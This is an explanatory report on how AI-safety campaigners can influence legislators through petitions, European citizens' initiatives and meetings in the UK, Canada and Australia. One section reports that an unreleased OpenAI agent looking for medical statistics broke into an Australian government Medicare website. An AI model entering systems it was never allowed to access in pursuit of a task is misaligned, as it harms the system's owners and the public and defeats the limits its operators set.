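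The successful AI petitions had narrower aims. The UK Parliament petition *Ban the use of AI for image, video and audio creation*, which cites misinformation and jobs in the creative sectors, had 13,960 signatures by June 2026. Another petition, which also passed 10,000, asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose their training data, a duty Baroness Kidron had failed to get through the Commons. ACID, a group that campaigns against design copying, urged people to sign it. The government made no new commitment in its reply, printed in ACID's *Government responds to petition on AI to protect creators’ rights*, but said ministers were considering such a duty as part of a review they had already announced in March.

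Staff also reject petitions that do not make a clear request. The UK Parliament petition *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence* asked for an international coalition to stop the research, which is similar to Woolley's request, but staff found it unclear what the government or Parliament was supposed to do. They rejected *Prioritise AI safety in response to the clear catastrophic and existential risks* for the same reason. When another petition on the site asked MPs to debate an AI law, staff told the petitioner to say what the law should cover. A volunteer is safer asking for one action, such as a law that makes developers report when they lose control of a system.

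### Canada, Australia and the United States

Canada's rules would have suited these British petitioners much better. An online petition to the Canadian House of Commons needs 500 signatures, but a paper one needs only 25. Every petition in the table would have met the paper threshold, and the government would have had to reply within 45 days of an MP presenting it. If the government misses the deadline, the matter goes to a parliamentary committee. The petitioner has to find an MP willing to present the petition, though the MP need not agree with it. This gives a volunteer a simple reason to ask for a meeting.

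In Australia, one person can petition the House of Representatives, and an online petition stays open for signatures for four weeks. The Petitions Committee can send it to the responsible minister for a reply. No number of signatures guarantees a debate, so a very large petition brings its organisers publicity but little procedural advantage over a smaller one.

The US Constitution protects the right to petition, but Congress has no comparable thresholds. A House member can file a constituent's petition with the clerk, who records it and refers it to a committee, but nobody has to respond. The White House ran a petition site, We the People, from 2011 to January 2021. It promised to respond to petitions that gathered enough signatures (eventually 100,000 in 30 days), but Congress did not have to act on them.

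### How a European Citizens' Initiative works

Anyone living in the EU can petition the European Parliament without co-signatories. Petitions must concern existing EU activities and cannot request new laws, according to the European Commission's *General aspects*. For example, a volunteer could complain that the AI Office was failing to enforce the rules on powerful models, but could not petition for a ban on superintelligence.

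The European Citizens' Initiative lets people ask the Commission directly for a new law. At least seven EU citizens living in seven different member states must propose an initiative. Before registering it, the Commission checks that it has the power to propose such a law and that the request is not frivolous, abusive or contrary to EU values. Registration does not imply endorsement. An initiative for a European holiday in honour of Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, got 254 signatures (Euronews, 2025).

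Organisers have a year to collect a million signatures. They must also pass a minimum in at least seven countries, which depends on the number of MEPs:

*Minimum signatures in a country = its number of MEPs × 720*

Germany's minimum is 96 × 720 = 69,120 signatures and Malta's is 4,320. The minimums for the seven smallest countries add up to only 38,880, so the million is usually the harder target. National authorities then check the signatures. Stop Destroying Videogames is an initiative to keep games playable after their publishers stop supporting them. According to the European Commission, it collected 1,448,270 signatures, of which the authorities accepted 1,294,188. At that rate of loss, organisers need to collect about 1.12 million signatures to have a million accepted.

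If everyone uses all the time allowed, with two months for registration, the process takes almost three years:

*2 (registration) + 6 (before collection starts) + 12 (collection) + 3 (delivery to national authorities) + 3 (checks) + 3 (submission) + 6 (reply) = 35 months*

The process can go faster. An initiative to suspend the EU's association agreement with Israel collected 1.3 million signatures in the first half of 2026, and its organisers submitted it on 12 November. The Commission's reply is due in May 2027, 16 months after the first signature. The organisers of a successful initiative meet the Commission and present their case at a European Parliament hearing. The Commission must then explain what it will do, but it can decline to propose a law, and organisers cannot appeal against that decision.

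### How many initiatives lead to a law

By October 2026 the Commission had registered 136 initiatives since the system began in 2012, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens push for sovereign AI governance with proposed “.IA” digital domain* (2026). It had replied to 14 successful ones by June, and the initiative on Israel is the fifteenth. About 11% of registered initiatives have therefore succeeded, though several are still collecting signatures. Success has become more common, with four initiatives passing a million signatures in 2025 alone, according to the EESC's *One million voices, one European space*.

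New laws have rarely followed European Citizens' Initiatives. In 2025 EFA, an alliance of regionalist parties, complained in *A heavy blow to direct democracy* that initiatives had resulted in not one "direct legislative act" in 13 years. The Commission had just turned down an initiative that EFA supported. The claim depends on the word "direct", because at least two initiatives preceded laws that met some of their demands. These were Right2Water and an initiative on the weedkiller glyphosate, which led to more openness about the safety studies that companies submit to regulators.

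Right2Water's organisers wanted EU law to recognise water as a human right and keep it out of private markets. The European Federation of Public Service Unions led the campaign and declared about €140,000 in funding, or roughly eight cents per valid signature. That figure excludes the work of unions whose staff and members gathered signatures across Europe. The campaign was also lucky in Germany, where a television comedian promoted it in January 2013. About three-quarters of its 1.66 million valid signatures were German.

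In June 2013, while people were still signing the initiative, the Commission removed water from a planned law on public contracts that campaigners feared would encourage privatisation. The organisers submitted the initiative that December. A revised drinking water law followed in December 2020. It requires governments to improve access to water, especially for vulnerable people, but does not recognise a human right to it. The Commission was already reviewing the old rules, so it might have proposed some of these changes anyway.

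### Citizens' initiatives on AI

No registered initiative proposes a pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence. The closest is the Creation of a European Digital Space (.IA) for Sovereign AI Governance, which the Commission registered on 6 October 2026. Its organisers want special rules for "high-trust digital spaces", places to test ethical AI, and talks to reserve ".IA" as an internet domain. citizens-initiative.eu's *Ongoing ECIs* lists 1,206 signatures for it by 15 October. That number is doubtful, because organisers must give the Commission ten working days' notice before they start collecting.

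An earlier initiative opposed mass surveillance with biometric technology such as facial recognition. It ran out of time in August 2022 with 78,092 of the one million signatures it needed. The AI Act later banned some of the practices the initiative opposed, with exceptions for the police. Digital rights groups behind the initiative had also lobbied MEPs, so their influence did not end when it failed.

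Other proposals were never registered. In *Reclaim the Future*, posted on the official ECI forum, Ballarin (2026) called for public, non-profit AI and international cooperation instead of an arms race. He began looking for organisers in March, and by August he still had fewer than the seven he needed. An anonymous contributor to the same forum (ECI Forum User, 2025) suggested a legal cap to stop the most powerful AI from "recursive, uncontrolled learning". An organiser of a new initiative for a universal basic income told Ballarin that progress in AI was part of their motivation. The Commission registered that initiative in July 2026, but two earlier ones on basic income had each collected fewer than 300,000 signatures.

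The Commission seldom refuses to register an initiative. It did so only twice between January 2020 and September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission decides on request for registration of a new initiative* (2025). In July 2026 it also refused the Save Europe Act, which it considered discriminatory towards migrants, according to The Good Lobby. An initiative for a treaty on superintelligence would probably be admissible, because the Commission has now registered the .IA organisers' request for international talks. In 2017 the EU's General Court also overturned the Commission's refusal to register an initiative against a planned trade agreement with the United States.

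PauseAI has groups in enough countries to find seven organisers easily. Finding a million signatories would be much harder, since about 100 people came to its demonstration in Brussels. Volt Europa's *We are the 1 million* argues that most initiatives fail because they start from scratch, and the party is recruiting people who agree in advance to hear about new ones. PauseAI would need a similar list, or partners with millions of members, before it began collecting signatures.

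### A signature or a meeting

Signing a petition takes about a minute, while meeting an MP can take hours of preparation and travel. But an MP learns from a signature only that a constituent supports a text someone else wrote. The MP cannot ask the signer questions and may never look at the petition. In a meeting, a voter can find out what the MP doubts and ask for something the MP is willing to do.

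A petition can oblige the British government to act, but not to do much. A single constituent can often get a letter from a minister by writing to an MP, whereas a petition needs 10,000 signatures to get a reply that may repeat the same policy. Iqbal Mohamed and Ben Lake obtained debates on advanced AI without the 100,000 signatures a petition needs to be considered for one. The government rejected a ban on superintelligence in September, so campaigners for a ban already know what it would say.

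Some people think petitions waste effort. A petitioner on the UK Parliament site complained in June 2026 that 10,000 signatures get "a copy-paste reply" and 100,000 get a debate that ministers can ignore. Signing might also make people feel they have done enough. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza (2014) found in experiments that people who showed token support for a cause publicly were less likely to help it afterwards than people who did so privately. But Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh (2013) found that people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity. Neither study tested whether signatories go on to meet a legislator.

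The best argument for British petitions is that their public data list signatures by constituency, with each MP's name, as in the file for Asplen-Taylor's petition (2026). An MP may care how many constituents signed even if they would ignore the national total. Spread evenly over 650 constituencies, 10,000 signatures come to about 15 each and 100,000 to about 154, while Woolley's 63 signatures would leave most MPs with none.

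A local group can do better by concentrating on one constituency. If volunteers collected 300 signatures there, the petition might still miss every official threshold, but they could take the figure to the MP's next surgery. They would have to keep their own contact list, because Parliament does not give petitioners the signatories' email addresses. Organisers of a European initiative may collect email addresses from people who consent, so even a failed initiative could leave them with thousands of people to ask to write to an MEP.

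## AI advocacy to legislators in Canada and Australia

Canada's low petition threshold gives a volunteer an easy reason to ask for a meeting with an MP. Canadian and Australian MPs who hear from a voter are then in much the same position as British MPs, because both countries took their system of government from Westminster. But Canadian committees have spent whole sessions on superintelligence, and an Australian government usually needs votes from other parties to get a bill through the Senate. Either difference could make contact from a voter more effective than it is in Britain.

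### Canadian MPs and senators

Canadian MPs need their party leader's approval to stand under the party's name, so they seldom vote against the leader. In April 2019 Justin Trudeau expelled two former ministers, Jody Wilson-Raybould and Jane Philpott, from the Liberal caucus after they criticised how his office had handled a criminal case. At the election that October, Wilson-Raybould kept her seat as an independent and Philpott lost hers. *Whipped* (2020), by the political scientist Alex Marland, describes how the parties also manage what their MPs say in public. Signing a campaign group's statement may therefore be a bigger step for a Canadian backbencher than for a British one.

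Canadian senators are freer from party control than MPs, since the prime minister appoints them and they can stay until they are 75. Justin Trudeau removed Liberal senators from his party's caucus in 2014, while in opposition, and as prime minister he appointed people from outside party politics. Most senators now belong to groups that do not tell them how to vote, such as the Independent Senators Group. Only Conservative senators still share a caucus with their party's MPs.

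Canada has no equivalent of the Parliament Acts, so its Senate can permanently block almost any bill. It usually proposes amendments and then defers to the House of Commons, as the Lords does. Each senator represents a province, so a volunteer can at least write to one as a resident of that province, though senators, like British peers, do not need votes.

### One employee and 120 briefings

Samuel Buteau runs ControlAI's work in Canada. He is an AI researcher who used to work with Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists, at the Mila institute in Quebec. ControlAI reports on its campaign page that it has briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, which is over a quarter of the Canadian Parliament. Buteau met 34 of them in February 2026. In Britain, Leticia García Martínez took about 17 months to brief 126 parliamentarians, but she started without a list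 of supporters to show people.

Such claims are easier to check in Canada than in Britain. An organisation whose paid staff spend enough of their time lobbying must report their arranged conversations with MPs and senators every month in a public register. Volunteers do not have to register, so there is no comparable record of meetings with constituents.

### Who told committees about superintelligence

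In March 2026 ControlAI claimed that its work had led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The Commons ethics committee, whose chair must by rule be an opposition MP, held most of them.

| Date | Committee | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Commons ethics | Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture |
| 26 January 2026 | Commons ethics | Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of AI Governance and Safety Canada |
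| 2 February 2026 | Commons ethics | Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute; David Krueger, of the University of Montreal |
| 5 February 2026 | Commons ethics | Evan Solomon, the AI minister |
| 15 April 2026 | Senate transport and communications | Connor Leahy, for ControlAI |

Buteau, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also testified.

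The dates weaken the broadest reading of ControlAI's claim. The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 019* (2025) records that the ethics committee agreed on 17 September 2025 to study AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated". ControlAI's nine months probably began that summer, since its page already lists the Senate committee that heard Leahy in April. Parliament was in recess for most of the time between then and the ethics committee's decision. The Commons industry committee agreed to another AI study on 22 September, according to the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 041* (2026), and the Senate authorised a third on 2 October. Three studies in about two weeks suggest that many legislators were already interested in AI. Canada had appointed its first AI minister in May 2025.

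ControlAI is more likely to have influenced who testified. In the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Leahy introduces himself as an adviser to ControlAI, and Alfour says he helped found it. Committee members suggest witnesses, and an MP who has just had a briefing knows whom to suggest.

Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security, start negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from building it on Canadian soil. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, raised the usual objection that other countries would take the lead if Canada stopped. Alfour, who had 20 seconds to reply, argued that no country could control a superintelligence, so Canada would lose nothing by not building one. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked how useful the government's AI safety institute was. Alfour answered that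 measuring the danger was no longer enough, and Lapointe called the witnesses' comments "very disturbing".

That session put the request for a ban on the public record, but Hardy did not get a proper answer to the question that matters most to many sceptics. A constituent could help by sending him an answer.

Tessari L'Allié's group, AI Governance and Safety Canada, had been working for longer. He told the committee that it had made recommendations to the federal government since 2022, according to testimony published by the Canadian House of Commons. The non-profit has members across the country and aims to make advanced AI safe and beneficial for everyone, which is a broader goal than a ban. None of the witnesses in the table represents PauseAI Canada, a volunteer group that does want a halt. Its members would be more useful meeting their own MPs, who have a reason to see constituents.

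### What Canadian committees can do

Canadian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses, but they cannot force people outside the country to appear. In 2019 the House of Commons ethics committee summoned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and he did not come. Most of the leading AI companies are also American, so committees could face the same problem with their executives.

The committees can also amend bills, which matters more to campaigners. In Britain, select committees investigate subjects, and a separate committee is set up to go through the text of each bill. In Canada, the same standing committee does both. MPs on the industry committee spent months hearing about AI in 2025 and 2026, and they would probably also amend a government bill on AI. They are therefore more likely to use what they learn from witnesses and constituents.

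So far the committees have produced recommendations on milder subjects. In April 2026 the Commons heritage committee asked for clear labels on AI-generated content, according to CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026). The industry committee finished its hearings on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026), writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada. On 18 June the Senate's social affairs committee published an interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026), and its final report is due by the end of December. If a Commons committee asks for a formal reply to its report, the government has 120 days to respond, twice as long as in Britain.

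Senators have also discussed the subject outside committees. Senator Rosemary Moodie opened a general debate on safe AI, and during that debate on 9 June another senator told the chamber that rival technology companies had united against AI-designed bioweapons (Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

### Thirty-three supporters of a treaty

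In June 2026 ControlAI launched a Canadian statement that asks for much more than the British one. Signatories want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit developing superintelligent AI. The campaign counts 33 politicians as supporters, but ControlAI's online list has only 13 entries because Martin Champoux signed for all Bloc Québécois MPs. The Bloc, which runs candidates only in Quebec, therefore accounts for about 21 of the 33. The others are four Conservative MPs, three Liberal MPs, one independent MP and four senators.

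Strict party discipline helps a campaign here. In Britain ControlAI had to win over nearly every MP separately, but in Canada one decision by the Bloc brought in about 21. Unlike a lone backbencher, the Bloc also gets a few days each year on which it chooses the motion that the Commons debates and votes on, and it could use one to call for a treaty. Liberal MPs would have to vote on the motion, though the government could ignore the result. But one signature doesn't show how many of the Bloc's MPs have thought about superintelligence.

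If the Bloc counts as one decision, about one in nine briefings has led to a signature, compared with nearly half in Britain. However, the British statement does not mention a ban, and British politicians have had longer to decide.

The three Liberals, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, were all former cabinet ministers. They had less to fear from annoying the prime minister than a newcomer hoping for promotion, but they also had less say than sitting ministers over whether Canada negotiates a treaty, because the cabinet makes that decision.

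### Canadian policy after the AI and Data Act

Canada came close to having a general AI law before any of these hearings. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. Critics complained that it left nearly all the details to later regulations and that ministers had consulted too few people. In 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. The bill died in January 2025, when Trudeau ended the parliamentary session while the industry committee was still reviewing it.

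Mark Carney's government, which took office two months later, has put more emphasis on getting people to use AI. Solomon told the ethics committee in February 2026 that the principle was "AI for all", with three pillars: build, empower and protect (Canadian House of Commons (2026)). He spoke three days after Tegmark, Aguirre and Krueger testified to the same MPs. Carney launched a national strategy under that name on 4 June, according to Kwamena and Shelest (2026), in *Recommended Readings*. *Think Twice*, a critical guide from the left-leaning Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, quotes the strategy's statement that Canadians "need to trust in its promise" if the country is to thrive.

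Six days after the launch, ministers introduced Bill C-34, which would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Tessari L'Allié called it a good first step but thought its effect would depend on the details (insauga, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, 2026). The bill deals with products that people already use, so it would do little to stop a company from developing a superintelligence.

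There is little sign that the hearings led to the bill, though the two came within months of each other. The public had been worried about chatbots for other reasons, and the witnesses on superintelligence had asked for something else. Nothing in the hearings suggests that letters from voters prompted them. For most Canadian volunteers, contacting an MP is therefore probably about as useful as it is in Britain. It is more useful for a voter whose MP sits on the industry committee, and perhaps for a Bloc MP's constituent who asks for a debate on the treaty.

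### Party rules and preferences in Australia

In Australia, the Liberals and Nationals in principle let their backbenchers vote against the party, which is known as crossing the floor. MPs and senators from the governing Labor Party pledge to vote as the caucus, the meeting of all the party's federal legislators, has decided. In June 2024, Labor Senator Fatima Payman voted for a Greens motion to recognise a Palestinian state. Labor suspended her from the caucus, and she left the party within ten days.

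The pledge covers only how Labor MPs vote, so they can still voice disagreement. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported a "doomed to failure" warning from inside Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's own party on the day he announced a national plan for AI in July 2026. A constituent who persuades a Labor backbencher can ask them to speak up in caucus, where the party settles its position before the vote.

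Australians also have more to offer an MP at election time than the British do, because they rank every candidate for the House of Representatives in order of preference (Australian Conservation Foundation, 2025). If nobody has more than half of the first preferences, the last-placed candidate drops out and those votes go to each voter's next choice, until someone has a majority. In 2022 Kate Chaney, an independent, won Curtin in Perth with about 29% of first preferences. The sitting Liberal had 41% and would have kept the seat under British rules.

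A voter can therefore give their first preference to a candidate who cares about AI without wasting the vote, and tell the sitting MP that their second preference is still open. This works only where the contest is close and enough voters care about AI. Voting is compulsory, so a small group can't gain influence just by turning out when others stay at home.

Chaney has since used her seat to press the government on AI, although Labor held 94 of the 150 seats in the House and did not need her vote. In April 2026 she criticised the government's "hands-off approach" and said Australians, not foreign "tech oligarchs", should decide the country's future (Kate Chaney's *MOU signals positive intent but Australians deserve stronger action* (2026)).

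### Good Ancestors and the 2025 election

Good Ancestors is a charity that develops policies on long-term problems. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, is also spokesperson for the campaign Australians for AI Safety, which in August 2024 published an open letter from experts who wanted the government to set up a safety institute (Australians for AI Safety 2024). The following January, the charity made an economic case for the institute to the Treasury. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) estimated that using AI could be worth between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, and argued that Australians were unusually worried about AI and would adopt it faster if an institute made it safer. The range is too wide to help with drawing up a budget, but a treasury is more likely to listen to an argument about growth than one about extinction.

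Before the May 2025 election, the campaign wrote another open letter asking for the institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails on high-risk uses. Good Ancestors' *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* describes a scorecard that showed voters where the candidates in each electorate stood, with a tool for contacting those who had not answered. The Greens got a "yes", while Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition each got a question mark, according to Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

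The charity later claimed that tens of thousands of people had used the scorecard (Good Ancestors' *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*). There is no sign that it moved many votes. Labor, which had a question mark on the scorecard, won by a landslide, and the Greens lost three of their four seats in the House. But few people choose a party for its AI policy, so the result is weak evidence of how well the campaign worked. A scorecard may have more effect by making candidates look up their party's position, which the contact tool gave them a reason to do.

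Australia's federal register of lobbyists covers hired firms but not an organisation's own staff, so the public can't count the charity's meetings with MPs as it could in Canada. The Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026) records that the foundation, a large philanthropic body, brought AI experts to Parliament House on 14 May 2026 to meet the deputy prime minister, two other ministers and a group of MPs. Ten days earlier, someone wrote to the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, about AI and made-to-order DNA, which people can buy from overseas and could use to build a pathogen. The letter, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, calls this a gap in biosecurity, a sensible framing for a minister responsible for biosecurity but not AI.

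PauseAI's Australian volunteers work on a much smaller scale. In February 2026 they sent 70 emails to policymakers and collected 70 signatures on a petition (PauseAI (2026)). In April they emailed every Liberal MP and senator about extinction risk from AI. Their log rarely records responses.

### From guardrails to a plan and back

Australian policy on AI rules has changed direction twice since 2024.

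| Date | Government's position | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Promises a safety institute | An international AI summit in Seoul |
| September 2024 | Proposes ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | A consultation that began in 2023 |
| November 2025 | Announces the AI Safety Institute | The election campaign and letters from experts |
| December 2025 | Drops the guardrails and relies on existing laws | A new industry minister; advice from the Productivity Commission to pause them |
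| July 2026 | Promises mandatory AI standards | Disputes over data centres and copyright |
| November 2026 | Adds safety duties, penalties and a regulator | A breach of a government health website |

When the government announced the institute, Australians for AI Safety (2025) presented it as a response to calls from the AI safety community since 2023. Those calls may have helped, but the government had already promised the institute in Seoul, three months before the open letter. The campaign's most plausible effect was to stop ministers from forgetting that promise. The institute's job is to evaluate AI systems, share information and support action on risks (Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*).

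A week later, the same campaign failed to get its other request, mandatory guardrails. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026) traces how the government moved away from the binding rules it had proposed. An institute costs the government a little money and places no duties on companies, whereas guardrails would have placed duties on businesses across the economy, and business groups had opposed them. A Senate committee had recommended a dedicated law in November 2024. Ministers did not reply until 1 April 2026, when they compared AI to electricity and the internet (Australian Government, 2026).

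Then, on 15 July, ministers announced that they would legislate after all. According to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, this suggested that the government had decided AI needed its own rules. But the standards that Albanese, Ayres and Charlton set out in *AI in Australia's interests* were mainly about things other than safety. Large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply, and companies would need artists' consent to train AI on their work. Musicians, journalists and towns near data centres had an obvious stake in those rules. The ministers mentioned safety only briefly and promised more in the coming weeks.

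In a speech on AI safety that month, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said governments would have to respond to dangers from frontier AI that they could not yet fully prove. He was encouraged that testers were finding bad behaviour in AI systems "before they can be discovered in the wild", but nobody had told him that one of those systems had already got into an Australian government website.

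### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent searching for medical statistics broke into a website that publishes figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI emailed the department responsible twelve weeks later, on 10 September (White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public later that month at the United Nations and called for a quick review. The agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, according to the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

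On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator to enforce its standards. Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to manage serious risks, keep their models secure at every stage and quickly report "misaligned behavior", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The safety institute would carry out independent checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that ministers are considering making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent harm by an AI model it developed.

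Ministers had announced the decision to legislate eight weeks before they heard of the breach, but the breach seems to have determined what the law would say about safety. The government took 16 months to answer a Senate committee but two months to answer an email from OpenAI, even though Albanese called the breach's direct damage minor. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) also described new scrutiny of data centre approvals.

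Campaigners had wanted mandatory rules long before the breach. Ministers could draw on their proposals and on an institute that could do the testing. Trade unions, which have more influence within Labor than any charity, also wanted mandatory rules. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) strongly welcomed the regulator in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*.

### Bargaining in the Australian Senate

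Ministers expect to introduce the standards in early 2027. The bill will need a majority in the Senate, which is 39 of the 76 votes if every senator takes part, because a tie defeats a bill. Labor had 29 seats when the current Senate first met in July 2025. The Senate can reject any bill, and a government that refuses to give way can ultimately only call an election for both chambers.

| Who votes with Labor | Total votes | Result |
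|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 29 | Fails |
| The Greens (10) | 39 | Passes |
| One Nation, small parties and independents (10) | 39 | Passes |
| The Coalition (27) | 56 | Passes |

Individual senators had more leverage in the previous parliament. In 2022 Labor and the Greens together were one vote short of a Senate majority. David Pocock, an independent, agreed to support a workplace bill, and in return the government set up an expert committee to advise on welfare payments before each budget. The Greens can now provide all ten votes Labor needs, so ministers usually don't need his.

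The Greens already support binding rules on AI, so a voter doesn't need to persuade them, but they have to decide how much to give up for those rules. On 24 November 2026, the government reached a deal in the Senate on a digital duty of care, which concerns the safety of online services, and it was also negotiating over gas that day (Remeikis 2026, *Bowen says transition away from fossil fuels “is happening”*). A party with several demands will drop some of them, and letters from voters could help keep AI from being dropped.

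Labor can also turn to the Coalition, which might ask for weaker rules in exchange for its votes. A technology company can ask Coalition senators for weaker rules as easily as a volunteer can ask the Greens for stricter ones. Both can influence the bill this way because the Senate has power over it. They would lack that opportunity in Britain, where a government with Labour's majority can overturn the Lords' decisions.

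Each state elects 12 senators, so voters can choose whom to approach. Someone in Brisbane can write to a Green, a Liberal and a Labor senator as a constituent of all three. A good question for any of them is whether the standards will cover unreleased models. The November announcement was about companies that want to operate in Australia, but the agent that broke into the Medicare site was running on a model that no Australian could buy.

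Australia's parliamentary joint committee on AI was due to report on risks and regulation by 30 November (GRACosway, 2026). Senate committees usually invite public submissions on important bills before the vote. A volunteer who makes a submission in early 2027, and copies it to a senator whose party's votes Labor might need, has a better chance of changing a clause than a British voter who writes to a backbencher about a bill that ministers have not agreed to introduce.
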